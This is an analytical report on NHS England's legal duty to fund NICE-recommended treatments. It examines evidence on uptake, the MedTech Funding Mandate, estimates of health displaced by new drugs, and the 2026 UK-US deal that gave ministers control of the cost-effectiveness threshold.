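The cost of tirzepatide was so high that NICE extended the deadline for full compliance to 12 years. So a mandate may most benefit treatments that are expensive enough for a commissioner to refuse but cheap enough for the NHS to absorb within three months, rather than the most expensive ones.

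None of this independently tests the conclusions of Sheldon and colleagues, because they drew them from several of the cases in the table. It is also easy to find a pattern once the results are known. A proper test would classify new recommendations by cost and professional support before anyone measured their uptake.

### Before and after January 2002

The start of the mandate could have provided such a test. The duty normally takes effect within three months of a NICE recommendation, so a study can't easily separate their effects. But when the government introduced the duty on 1 January 2002, it included drugs that NICE had already appraised. NICE had recommended the taxanes about a year and a half earlier, in mid-2000, and orlistat about nine months earlier.

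Researchers could use an interrupted time series to test for a change in January 2002, when the mandate took effect, as well as at the date of each recommendation. If the mandate worked, the use of defibrillators should have grown faster from then on, because a lack of money had been limiting it. Extractions of healthy wisdom teeth should not have changed, because NICE had advised against them and commissioners had nothing to fund. If extractions also fell then, that would suggest something other than the mandate was affecting the NHS.

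Sheldon and colleagues could not run this test because the defibrillator figures they used ended with the last quarter of 2001, just before the duty took effect. Those figures came from a national register that covered about 95% of the devices implanted. Even national data may be too variable to reveal a modest effect. Wisdom tooth extractions, for example, had been falling since 1995, and the estimated change after NICE's advice was 9 fewer a month, with a confidence interval from 58 fewer to 40 more.

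A longer series would also have to account for the NHS budget, which was growing quickly in the early 2000s. Commissioners with more money might have bought more defibrillators whatever the law required. A comparison with treatments that NICE had not yet appraised would help separate the two explanations, since those treatments would have benefited from the larger budgets but not from the mandate.

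The Cancer Drugs Fund was already paying for pertuzumab in breast cancer that had spread when NICE recommended it, and use did not jump after the recommendation. This is what one would expect if the duty to fund works mainly by making money available. But this is one drug, and its use might have levelled off or fallen if the Fund had stopped paying and no duty had replaced it.

### England and Scotland

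Scotland is an obvious comparison because it has a similar health service but appraises new medicines separately. The Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC) advises the health boards that run the NHS there. Regulation 7 applies only to English bodies, and SMC advice creates no equivalent statutory duty to fund a medicine within three months. The Scottish Government still expects boards to make an accepted medicine, or a suitable alternative, available to patients. Each board's committee decides how the medicine fits into its formulary.

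The comparison is therefore between a legal duty and a strong government expectation. If uptake were the same in both countries, that would suggest the legal form makes little difference. It would not show that commissioners would fund new medicines if they were completely free to decline.

Comparing prescriptions per person would not be enough, because NICE and the SMC often publish their decisions on different dates and can recommend the same drug for different groups of patients. The two countries may also differ in the prices their health services pay, their rates of disease and their special funds for new drugs. A careful study would choose drugs that both bodies had accepted for the same patients, then measure the share of eligible patients treated the same length of time after each decision. It would also compare growth in use before the decisions, in case one country had started using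 the drugs sooner.

Dentists cut their use of antibiotics equally in both countries, although only those in England had a contractual duty to follow NICE. But stopping an antibiotic saves money, so the duty should have made little difference. We can't use this result to predict what would happen with a cancer drug costing thousands of pounds.

### Devices and the MedTech Funding Mandate

In April 2021, NHS England launched the MedTech Funding Mandate to speed up the use of selected medical devices, diagnostic tests and digital products. Despite its name, the mandate is an NHS England policy, separate from the legal duty in regulation 7. NHS England says it is meant to remove funding barriers. It covers only products that NICE has already recommended, so a study could try to measure the mandate's effect separately from the recommendation's.

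NHS England's *Medical technology (MedTech) funding mandate and support* requires a product to have positive NICE guidance, save the NHS money within three years and add no more than £20 million to national spending in any of the first three years. The original savings test was stricter, with NHS England (2021) requiring a net saving within the first 12 months and more than £1 million in savings across England over five years. Commissioners typically pay for the products from their existing budgets.

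The policy has covered 12 products, starting with four in 2021–22. NHS England reports the following results for those four:

| Product | What it does | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow | Builds a 3D model of the heart's arteries from a scan | Monthly patients up 35% during 2021–22 |
| SecurAcath | Holds a long-term catheter in place | From 1,500 patients a month in 2021 to 9,270 in 2023 |
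| gammaCore | Stimulates a nerve to treat cluster headaches | 19 more hospital trusts in 2021–22; now offered by 95% of eligible providers |
| Placental growth factor tests | Help rule out pre-eclampsia in pregnancy | Eight more trusts in 2021–22 |

The sixfold rise for SecurAcath is large enough to take seriously. But NHS England does not give figures for similar products outside the policy or show how quickly use of these four was growing before April 2021. Hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic in that first year, when use of many services would have risen anyway. And because NHS England selects products that save money, hospitals had a reason to adopt them without being told to.

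More trusts adopted gammaCore and the pre-eclampsia tests even after the products' ring-fenced national funding ended. This might mean that a mandate can work without extra money, contrary to what the pertuzumab case suggests. Or the earlier funding may have paid for training and introduced the products to doctors, who then kept using them because they worked well.

A better study would take devices with positive NICE guidance and compare those that narrowly met the entry criteria with those that narrowly missed them, over the same months. Some must have narrowly missed, perhaps because their savings took slightly too long to arrive. This comparison would remove much of the difference between the two groups other than the duty to fund. There may be too few products for a firm answer, and NHS England is adding none in 2026–27 while it reviews the policy.

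The policy also excludes the cases in which a mandate might matter most. A device that improves patients' health but costs the NHS more overall does not qualify, however good value it is. Technology appraisals regularly recommend drugs of that kind.

### The National HealthTech Access Programme

Since February 2026, the few products that the National HealthTech Access Programme puts through a technology appraisal no longer have to save money to get a funding mandate, provided that NICE judges them good value.

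Its first two topics are the capsule sponge test and AI tools for breast and prostate cancer. The AI tools analyse images of tissue samples, highlight suspicious areas and grade tumours, which should leave pathologists more time for difficult cases. NICE says ministers have referred two further topics, subject to more evidence: better ways to detect womb cancer in women with unexplained bleeding, and AI that helps to read chest X-rays when GPs suspect lung cancer.

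The sponge test is further along. A patient swallows a capsule attached to a string, and the capsule dissolves in the stomach to release a small sponge. A health worker pulls the sponge up by the string, collecting cells from the oesophagus (the food pipe) on the way. A laboratory checks the cells for signs of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that occasionally leads to cancer. The usual alternative is an endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the oesophagus with a camera.

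In draft guidance published on 16 November 2026, NICE proposed offering the sponge test instead of an initial endoscopy to people with persistent acid reflux and several risk factors for cancer, according to IBTimes UK's *Can a 7-Minute Cancer Sponge Test Replace Invasive Endoscopy Procedures?* (2026). People with abnormal results may still need an endoscopy. The draft also covers some people who already have Barrett's oesophagus. *NICE backs 1 Cancer Sponge Test offer in England* (Carter, 2026) reports that some of them are not having check-ups as often as they should.

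Draft guidance creates no duty to fund. NICE has scheduled the final guidance for 24 February 2027, so the duty would begin in late May, after the usual three months. Until then the programme can't provide evidence about the effect of a mandate, but the NHS could use the time to record how many tests each area carries out.

The test is already used in parts of England. Thousands of people have had it in NHS pilots, and *Pharmacies pilot test for prevention of oesophageal cancer* (Krol, 2026) describes a trial in 12 pharmacies in London and the East Midlands. The charity Cancer Research UK says English services can already get the test through national supply routes "with funding in place". Use therefore has less room to rise suddenly in 2027. If it does rise sharply in areas that already had the money, the extra funding is less likely to be the cause.

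The mandate may come with money as well as a duty. NICE tells NHS decision makers that recommended technologies "will receive national NHS funding, similar to medicines", whereas regulation 7 provides no new money. If a national budget pays for the tests, a rise in use will be hard to attribute to the duty alone. Researchers would need to know who paid in each area and from when.

They would also need a comparison group, because NICE's recommendation could increase use even without a mandate. Suppose that an area goes from 20 sponge tests a month to 50 after the duty begins. Over the same period, a similar test that NICE recommends without a mandate goes from 20 to 35. If the two would otherwise have grown equally, the mandate accounts for 15 of the extra 30 sponge tests:

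Estimated effect = (50 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 15 tests a month

The way NICE selects topics makes that assumption doubtful. In a 2026 consultation, NICE proposed three conditions that a topic must meet before NICE asks ministers to refer it. The technology must be one that "would benefit from a funding mandate", have enough evidence for a firm decision either way, and have the potential to transform services. The group choosing topics would also consider any limit on the money available. Topics that fail go to the ordinary HealthTech programme, whose guidance is advisory.

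Products with a mandate would therefore tend to have better evidence and more political support than products without one, and both could raise uptake. The requirement to transform services could lower uptake, because products that do this are difficult to introduce. NICE plans to publish its reasons for each choice, which would help researchers find topics that met two of the conditions and narrowly missed the third. These topics would make a better comparison group than the whole advisory programme.

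The sponge is meant to spare people an endoscopy and find disease earlier, so as well as counting tests, the NHS would need to record how many eligible people were offered the test, how many accepted and how many had an endoscopy anyway. With these figures from each ICB, researchers could see whether a mandate narrows the gap between areas or mainly increases use where doctors had already adopted the test.

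## Does compulsory funding produce more health than it displaces?

Compulsory funding probably does not produce more health than it displaces at the prices the NHS has paid for new drugs. The largest study of the question estimates that drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million QALYs, and that the same money would have produced 5 million elsewhere in the NHS. Whether there was a loss at all depends on the cost of producing a QALY in the rest of the NHS, which is uncertain.

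### How one treatment displaces another

NICE says that the NHS must use existing budgets to pay for any medicine NICE recommends, so a commissioner has to spend less on services it has no duty to fund, such as community nursing or IVF. Economists call this displacement. The commissioner may be able to do this without closing anything, by leaving posts vacant, letting waiting times grow or delaying a new service.

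Take the imaginary drug that costs £12,000 more per patient than current care and adds 0.4 QALYs. Its ICER of £30,000 is within NICE's normal range. But the threshold only shows what NICE is willing to pay. The effect on patients as a whole depends on what the NHS pays for a QALY elsewhere, which the health department puts at £15,000:

QALYs displaced = £12,000 ÷ £15,000 = 0.8

Net health effect = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 QALYs

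If 1,000 patients take the drug, they gain 400 QALYs and other people lose 800. For the gains to match the losses, the drug could cost only £6,000 more per patient than current care, so the company would have to cut its price from £16,000 to £10,000.

### The drugs NICE recommended from 2000 to 2020

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health*, made this calculation for 183 drugs that NICE first appraised within five years of their licence. Many of the drugs have several uses, so the study covers 339 appraisals. The researchers took each drug's extra cost and QALY gain per patient from NICE's documents, using the committee's preferred figures where they could find them.

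They also needed to know how many patients took each drug, which the NHS does not record centrally across hospitals and GPs. They bought sales data from the company IQVIA and divided the amount sold by a standard daily dose to get the number of days of treatment. They used surveys of prescribers to split those days between the diseases each drug treats, then divided by the average length of treatment to get the number of patients. For example, sales of 3.65 million daily doses would mean 10,000 patients if each took the drug for a year, or 20,000 if each took it for six months.

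The method is rough, but a mistake in the number of patients changes a drug's benefits and costs in the same proportion, so it can change the size of the drug's net loss but can't turn the loss into a gain. The overall result stayed negative when the researchers assumed longer or shorter treatment.

They estimate that 19.82 million patients received the drugs:

| Type of drug | Extra cost | QALYs gained | QALYs forgone | Net effect |
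|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | £22.7 billion | 0.64 million | 1.51 million | −0.87 million |
| Immune system | £25.7 billion | 1.10 million | 1.71 million | −0.61 million |
| Heart and blood vessels | £16.0 billion | 0.97 million | 1.07 million | −0.10 million |
| All others | £10.7 billion | 1.04 million | 0.71 million | +0.33 million |
| **Total** | **£75.1 billion** | **3.75 million** | **5.00 million** | **−1.25 million** |

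In 69% of the appraisals, the drug displaced more health than it produced. Drugs for infections had the lowest median ICER, at £6,478, compared with £30,000 for cancer drugs. In 2010, NICE recommended trastuzumab for stomach cancer that had spread, at £43,206 per QALY. At that price, other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one gained. Naci and colleagues calculate that the extra cost of new drugs needed to be a median of 42% lower for them to improve the population's health.

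Several of the researchers' choices favoured the drugs. When a committee did not settle on one ICER, the researchers used the lowest. They also accepted NICE's predictions of long-term benefit, although most cancer drugs have no evidence of longer survival when NICE assesses them. But they left out a few drugs that NICE had moved into its guidelines, and those drugs may have been unusually good value. NICE had redacted some of the QALY figures and refused a freedom of information request for them, so the researchers filled the gaps from other sources.

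The study measures the effect of using these drugs, not the effect of the duty to fund them. Commissioners would have bought some of them anyway, as they did with taxanes before the duty began. The duty's share of the loss depends on which drugs they would have refused. If they had refused only the drugs that were the worst value, the duty could account for most of the loss but little of the use.

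### What the NHS pays for a QALY elsewhere

The £15,000 figure comes from research led by economists at the University of York. They compared health spending and deaths across 152 areas of England to see how far extra spending reduces deaths. Areas with sicker people tend to have both higher spending and more deaths, so the researchers used social and economic characteristics that predict how much an area spends but, they argue, affect deaths only through that spending. They then converted the fall in deaths into QALYs.

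The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) gives the York result as £12,981 per QALY and rounds it up to £15,000. The department uses the rounded figure to assess its own policies, so if a policy takes £15 million from the NHS, it counts patients as losing 1,000 QALYs.

The choice of figure decides the result for NICE's drugs. The table keeps the £75.1 billion cost and the 3.75 million QALYs gained, and changes only the cost of a QALY elsewhere:

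| Cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS | QALYs forgone | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | 9.39 million | −5.64 million |
| £15,000 | 5.00 million | −1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.76 million | About zero |
| £30,000 | 2.50 million | +1.25 million |

The break-even point is about £20,000 because the NHS paid that much, on average, for each QALY the drugs produced. Some drugs cost much less per QALY than NICE's threshold allowed, and a few saved money.

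The £8,000 figure is a more recent York estimate. Claxton, Lomas and colleagues use it in *Sampson and Cookson's commentary* to calculate that £1 million spent on a drug at £30,000 per QALY produces 33 QALYs and displaces 125. Lomas also worked on the study of NICE's drugs, which is therefore not an independent check on the York research.

The main weakness of the York figure is that it relies on assumptions about things the data do not record. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, tested several of them:

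- **Years of life gained.** The York team assumed that a person whose death the NHS prevents lives another 4.5 years on average. Assuming two years raises the original estimate from £12,936 to £29,314.
- **Quality of life.** The team assumed that extra spending reduces the burden of illness by the same percentage as it reduces the burden of early death. In a later version of the estimate, 500 of the 694 QALYs gained from an extra £10 million depend on this. Halving that part raises the cost of a QALY from £14,410 to £22,497.
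- **Diseases without usable data on deaths.** The team had to apply results from about half of its 23 disease categories to most of the others. A different way of doing this raises the £14,410 only to £15,985.

York researchers have defended these assumptions by asking clinical and policy experts to judge them (Soares, Sculpher and Claxton, 2020, *Health Opportunity Costs*). The experts' answers implied that the true cost of a QALY was, if anything, lower than the original estimate. Zamora and Towse object that the exercise added the future benefits of this year's spending without subtracting the benefits this year's patients received from earlier spending. Their criticism is reasonable, but it does not show that the original estimate was too low.

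Zamora and Towse show that the true figure could plausibly be between £20,000 and £30,000, in which case NICE's drugs did no net harm. They don't claim that £29,314 is correct, and they have no new data on spending and health. Towse works at the Office of Health Economics, which has taken research funding from the drug industry, and the York team is defending its own work. Daniel Howdon, a health economist at the University of Leeds, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at population health displacement versus benefits* that he knows of no better estimates than York's, though he has previously published with one of the study's authors. On current evidence, a net loss is therefore most likely, but its size is very uncertain.

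### Inflation, rebates and later price cuts

The ABPI, the drug companies' trade body, rejects the study's conclusion. In *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, Victoria Jordan gives its reasons, starting with the doubts about the £15,000 figure. She adds that inflation would have raised it to £19,085 by December 2024. That adjustment matters for decisions today, but the study used the prices at the time of each appraisal, between 2000 and 2020. Even at £19,085, the drugs would have displaced about 3.94 million QALYs, slightly more than they produced.

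Jordan also contrasts the £15,000, an estimate of what it costs the NHS to produce a QALY, with the £70,000 that the Treasury says a QALY is worth to society. If the NHS can produce QALYs for so much less than they are worth, the government has a good reason to give it more money. But a commissioner with a fixed budget still gets more health by buying QALYs at £15,000 than at £30,000.

Her point about rebates is stronger. Companies pay back part of their income from branded medicines, and these payments came to £6.5 billion between 2019 and 2023. Naci and colleagues left rebates out because the rates were fairly low during most of their study. At £15,000 per QALY, the rebates on these drugs would have had to reach almost £19 billion to offset the loss.

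Another defence of high prices is that drugs become much cheaper when their patents expire. The study's result was still negative when the researchers assumed a 90% price cut for every drug with a cheaper copy. But only 35 of the 183 drugs had one by 2020, and more than half of the appraisals dated from 2015 or later, so the researchers could not count later savings. Claxton and colleagues cite other York research that looked at the longer term and found that cheaper copies do not make up for the earlier losses.

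### Benefits outside the NHS

The ABPI's *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* argues that the government should consider economic growth, investment and innovation as well as opportunity cost. Jordan says that NICE's threshold influences where companies run trials and build factories.

The Department of Health and Social Care has a formula for part of this benefit. It assumes that companies spend 25% of any extra income on research, that 3.6% of that research takes place in the UK, and that it brings wider benefits worth 30% of its cost:

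Wider benefit of £1 million in extra income = £1 million × 0.25 × 0.036 × 0.3 = £2,700

The department also assumes that UK shareholders receive 29% of the extra profit, or up to £290,000. Taking £1 million from the NHS deprives patients of about 67 QALYs, worth £4.7 million at £70,000 each. The formula is only illustrative and leaves out any effect on the UK's reputation as a place to do business. That effect would have to be very large to make up the difference, and the department thinks factors such as skilled staff matter more than drug prices when companies decide where to invest.

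The care that a drug displaces can also help people return to work or reduce their need for social care, so a fair comparison would have to count these wider benefits too.

A net loss of QALYs could also be justified if the drugs help people in greater need, which is why NICE gives extra weight to severe disease. But the people who lose out may be just as ill, and Howdon argues that being hard to identify does not make their health matter less.

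### Looking for the services that were cut

Jordan says that cutting existing services to pay for new drugs "does not usually happen". The best evidence for this comes from Wales, where health boards also had three months to fund treatments recommended by NICE. For *Opportunity Costs of Implementing NICE Decisions in NHS Wales* (2014), Karlsberg Schaffer, Sussex and colleagues interviewed ten senior managers, at least one from each of the seven boards, about how the boards had paid for NICE's recommendations between October 2010 and March 2013. The drug industry funded the study.

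None of the managers could name a service that their board had cut to pay for a particular appraisal. Most boards predicted which drugs NICE would recommend in the coming year, and five of the seven set money aside for them. The boards also looked for efficiency savings, such as treating patients without an overnight stay. When one board could not afford expensive drugs for an eye disease, the Welsh Government contributed to the cost.

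Paying for NICE's recommendations did displace some care, however. One manager saw a strong link between their combined cost and the board's decision not to offer fidaxomicin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection that patients often catch in hospital. These costs had also delayed new medical equipment and a better computer system for prescribing. A manager at another board thought that some patients might have waited longer for treatment.

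A board that sets money aside for new drugs cannot spend it on anything else, so the displacement may happen when the board sets its budget, before NICE has published anything. A government bail-out moves the loss to another public service.

Efficiency savings are harder to interpret. Suppose a board saves £1 million by shortening hospital stays and spends it on a new drug. If it would have made the saving anyway, the drug displaced whatever else the £1 million could have bought. If it made the saving only because it had to pay for the drug, patients may have lost nothing. The Welsh boards were already under pressure to save because health spending per person was falling by 1% a year, even before adjusting for inflation. They would probably have made many of the savings anyway.

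The York method avoids this problem because it does not need to identify what each area cut. If areas with less money had simply become more efficient, the researchers would have found that spending had little effect on deaths, but they found a substantial effect. The interviews are more useful for showing how boards make these decisions. None of the seven boards routinely used explicit criteria to decide what to fund. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the services Scottish boards were planning to add, delay or cut varied enormously in value for money.

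### Two separate faults

A high threshold and a duty that protects only some treatments can each cause a net loss. Suppose that an ICB has to find £12,000 for a new drug and could take it from one of two services. One is an older drug that NICE has recommended, which produces a QALY for every £25,000. The other is group therapy for people with mental illness. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, put the cost of mental health treatments like this at £541 to £10,905 per QALY, so assume £5,000. The table shows the net effect in QALYs:

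| ICER of the new drug | ICB cuts the older drug | ICB cuts group therapy |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 | 0.40 − 2.40 = −2.00 |
| £15,000 | 0.80 − 0.48 = +0.32 | 0.80 − 2.40 = −1.60 |

The ICB would do the least harm by cutting the older drug, but the duty to fund forbids this. A lower threshold would help by requiring the new drug to produce twice as much health for the same money. Patients would still lose overall, because the ICB would still have to cut group therapy, which produces even more health for that money. If group therapy cost £15,000 per QALY, patients would break even under the lower threshold.

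The two faults also need different remedies. For the first, NICE could apply a lower threshold to push prices down, although some companies might withdraw their drugs instead, but the government raised the threshold in April 2026. For the second, the government could let ICBs stop funding older treatments that are no longer good value, or extend the duty to the best-value services in NICE's guidelines. Extending the duty would leave ICBs with fewer places to find savings, so services still unprotected would face larger cuts.

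The evidence for the first fault is much better. The study of NICE's drugs compares their cost with an average for the whole NHS, so it can't show whether ICBs cut services that are better or worse value than that average. Cheshire and Merseyside's cut to IVF shows that ICBs reduce care that NICE considers good value, but nobody has traced that cut to the cost of new drugs. Researchers would need a record of what each ICB reduced or postponed, with an estimate of the health lost, but ICBs have no duty to keep such a record.

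## Who controls a body whose recommendations bind?

NICE's committees decide which drugs the NHS must pay for, but since March 2026 ministers have had the power to set the cost-effectiveness threshold that the committees apply. The government took that power to carry out a trade agreement with the United States. Authority over public money seems to attract this kind of pressure, though NICE has also faced fierce disputes over advice that nobody had to follow.

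### What protects an individual appraisal

NICE publishes its methods, so outsiders can check whether a committee has treated one drug more generously than another. Some committee members come from the life sciences industry. All members must declare their interests, and NICE can exclude anyone with a financial stake in the outcome.

Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, said in June 2026 that NICE holds a public consultation on every piece of guidance, in evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). In appraisals, however, NICE normally skips the consultation if the appraisal committee accepts the company's case.

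Organisations that NICE consults can appeal against its recommendations and then go to court, and the courts have ruled against NICE. In 2006 NICE restricted the Alzheimer's drug donepezil to people with moderate disease. Eisai, the company that developed the drug, wanted to test the economic model behind the decision, but NICE gave it a read-only copy. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that this was unfair, without deciding whether the drug was worth its price, and NICE had to release a version that Eisai could run.

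Ministers still cannot direct the substance of a recommendation, but raising the cost-effectiveness threshold makes every new medicine easier to approve. Until 2026, NICE's board decided whether to change the threshold, and it had to consult first and justify any change by its effects on health and social care.

### The agreement with the United States

The UK and US governments announced a preliminary deal on 1 December 2025. The US would charge no tariffs on British medicines for at least three years, and the UK would pay more for new medicines. The UK government's *Landmark UK-US pharmaceuticals deal to safeguard medicines access and drive vital investment* said that NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. At the time, ministers had no legal power to make NICE change the threshold.

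The full text followed on 2 April 2026, in the USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026) (the USTR is the US government's trade office). Besides the new threshold, the UK promised to:

- pay 25% more, after discounts, for newly launched medicines
- double spending on new medicines, from 0.3% of GDP in 2026 to 0.6% by 2036
- limit the rebate that companies pay on branded medicines to 15% while the current voluntary scheme lasts
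- avoid cancelling out the price rise through larger discounts or stricter controls on use.

The threshold accounts for only part of the 25%. Its lower end rose by 25% but its upper end by only 17%, and the government expects NICE's new scores for states of health to contribute too. The promise about discounts and controls rules out some of the ways the NHS might have recovered the money. Ministers from both countries will review progress every year, and either government can end the arrangement with six months' notice.

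### Changing the law to fit

On 9 December 2025, eight days after the announcement, the health department opened a five-week consultation on letting ministers set the threshold. It did not ask whether the threshold should go up, or directly whether ministers should have the power. *Changes to NICE regulations* gives the 203 responses:

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
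| Limit the power to NICE's standard threshold | 48 | 115 | 40 |
| Apply it to all NICE guidance that makes recommendations on health spending | 70 | 107 | 26 |
| Drop NICE's duty to consult on the resulting changes | 29 | 155 | 19 |

The answers to the first question are a poor measure of opposition, because people disagreed for opposite reasons. Many objected to ministers having any such power, while some businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. Opposition to dropping the duty to consult was much clearer, and included 60 of the 76 organisations that replied.

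The government went ahead with both changes. It argued that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a figure ministers had already decided, although NICE could still choose to consult on how to apply it. The original proposal covered NICE's guidance more generally, but ministers' final power to set the threshold covers only technology appraisals and highly specialised technologies guidance, the two programmes whose recommendations carry a funding mandate.

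The government signed the regulations into law on 2 March 2026, the day before it published its response to the consultation. They took effect on 24 March, and NICE adopted the new range on 31 March. Under the procedure the government used, regulations stand unless either House of Parliament votes to annul them.

Two parliamentary committees raised concerns, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). A Lords committee found that the government had not given enough information to explain the policy's aim or how it would work. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the technical quality of regulations, reported that ministers had made an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power under which they made these regulations. It made that criticism of only four of the 1,324 instruments it examined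 in the 2024–26 session, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*.

When the joint committee considered the regulations on 15 April, NICE had already been using the new threshold for two weeks. Members of both Houses proposed motions against the regulations, but the period for objections ended on 27 April and the motions lapsed with the parliamentary session two days later.

### What the higher threshold buys

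NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. Benger's example was givinostat, which treats the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. NICE would very likely have had to reject it under the old range. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) credits the change with two more approvals, one for a brain cancer and one for a rare stomach cancer. The ABPI estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

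These extra approvals may be the smaller part of the cost. With a limit of £30,000 per QALY, a company whose drug adds 0.4 QALYs can charge up to £12,000 more than current care costs. With a limit of £35,000, it can charge up to £14,000 more. If NICE would have recommended the drug anyway, the NHS could pay another £2,000 per patient for the same health gain. Companies may not always be able to charge the maximum, but Benger accepted that prices might rise generally.

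The government has been reluctant to put a figure on the cost. The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment, *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), has "N/A" in every box for costs, because the department reasoned that any cost would come from using the new power rather than from creating it. In June 2026 Benger told the Lords committee that he could not quantify the cost either, and that he had not seen the government's assessment of the deal. Lord Drayson, a member of the committee, asked how anyone could negotiate such a change without being able to measure its impact.

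In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to examine whether the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal was value for money. They pointed to the lack of a comprehensive impact assessment (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

*Trump drug deal set to cost £45bn and 229,000 lives* (2026), a report in the Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper, says an analysis in *The BMJ* estimates that the deal will divert almost £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and cause more than 229,000 avoidable deaths in England. The money would come from other care only if the government provided no extra funding, as the party's *The New UK-US Trade Deal Means NHS Must Pay Billions* (2026) makes clear.

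A rough calculation from the spending targets gives a similar total. The UK has promised to spend 0.35% of GDP on new medicines by the end of 2028, 0.40% by 2030 and 0.60% by 2036. If spending rises steadily between those dates, the yearly amounts above 0.3% add up to about 1.55% of one year's GDP. UK GDP is roughly £3 trillion:

Extra spending to 2036 = 0.0155 × £3 trillion = about £46 billion

This figure is for the whole spending commitment, and changing the threshold is only one way of meeting it. At £15,000 per QALY, £45 billion would produce 3 million QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. The new medicines would also improve health, so the net loss would be smaller. The estimate of deaths is less certain than the estimate of spending because it depends on what the NHS would otherwise have achieved with the money.

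### Should ministers set the threshold?

The government argues that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that elected ministers should answer for that choice. They can also consider trade, jobs and investment, which are outside NICE's remit. NICE accepts that overall spending is for the government to decide. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Office of Health Economics agrees that ministers arguably should set the threshold, since it ought to reflect what society wants.

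Little evidence supported the old range, although critics say that a trade bargain replaced evidence. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, NICE formally adopted the range in 2004 as a pragmatic compromise, based on what its committees had already been accepting. Ministers therefore did not overrule a measurement of what the NHS could achieve with the money.

The new range is, however, further than the old one from the best measurement available. The department's own figure of £15,000 per QALY would support a lower threshold if health were the only aim. Avoiding tariffs might justify paying more, but to show that, the government would have to compare the value of the tariff deal with the care the NHS would lose. OHE asks whether any evidence supported the new range, and wants independent experts to advise on future changes through a predictable process.

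The funding mandate makes the power more attractive to ministers. A health secretary can raise the threshold without asking Parliament for more money, and regulation 7 then obliges commissioners to pay for whatever NICE recommends. In *Changes to NICE regulations (Cost effectiveness threshold)*, the Royal College of General Practitioners expected the cost to come from existing health budgets and to reach ICBs. *Policy Pantomime*, a critical newsletter by occamresearch, proposes a ring-fenced medicines budget instead, in which ministers would decide the total and NICE would advise on how to get the most health from it. That would make the political choice easier to see, although ministers could still set the total too high.

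The same newsletter warns that a future health secretary could raise the threshold to £40,000 or £50,000 without having to consult anyone. The health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament that there should be a "high bar" for changes and that ministers would use the power rarely (Merron (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*). A later government could abandon that intention. Ministers could also use the power to lower the threshold.

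Pressure for another rise is likely before long. The agreement commits the UK to consult industry on a new pricing scheme, and mentions possible "further refinement" of thresholds for different medicines. The new scheme is due by January 2029, the month the US promise on tariffs expires, so drug companies and the US government will both have reasons to ask for more around then.

In May 2026 the campaign groups Global Justice Now and Just Treatment threatened to take the government to court over the new power, which they called "unlawful and undemocratic" (Pye, *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence*, 2026). Ministers have also brought economic policy into NICE's work by agreement. In July the Department of Health and Social Care published *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026), which sets priorities for how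 NICE should support growth.

### Paying for cancer drugs that NICE rejected

An earlier government bypassed NICE without changing its threshold. NICE had rejected several expensive cancer drugs, and before the 2010 election the Conservatives promised to pay for such drugs. The NHS may buy drugs that NICE has rejected, so the new coalition government only had to provide the money. Its Cancer Drugs Fund, which began in full in April 2011 with £200 million a year, paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected, had not yet appraised or had not recommended for the patients concerned.

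The cost of the Cancer Drugs Fund rose to £416 million in 2014–15, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015). Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues (2017), in *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, put the total at £1.27 billion between 2010 and 2016. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 85,000 QALYs in other services.

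Aggarwal and colleagues examined the trial evidence for the 47 drug uses that the Fund covered in January 2015. Only 18 of them (38%) had been shown to lengthen life, by a median of 3.1 months. Some of the others may have relieved symptoms or delayed the growth of tumours. The Fund's data on its own patients were too poor to show how much they benefited, so the evaluation relied on trials, whose patients are often younger and healthier.

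In July 2016 NHS England relaunched the Fund, with NICE deciding which drugs enter it. The Fund now pays for cancer drugs that NICE recommends with managed access. The original Fund was poor value, but it had its own budget, so auditors could see that it was overspending. The cost of a higher threshold is much harder to find because it is spread across the budgets of NHS England and every ICB.

### A dispute over advice

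NICE's guideline on ME/CFS shows that a recommendation can attract strong pressure even when there is no legal duty to fund it. ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome) causes severe exhaustion that typically gets worse after activity. In 2007 NICE recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in planned steps, for people with mild or moderate illness. Two patients challenged the guideline in the High Court, arguing partly that some of the people who wrote it were biased, but lost in 2009.

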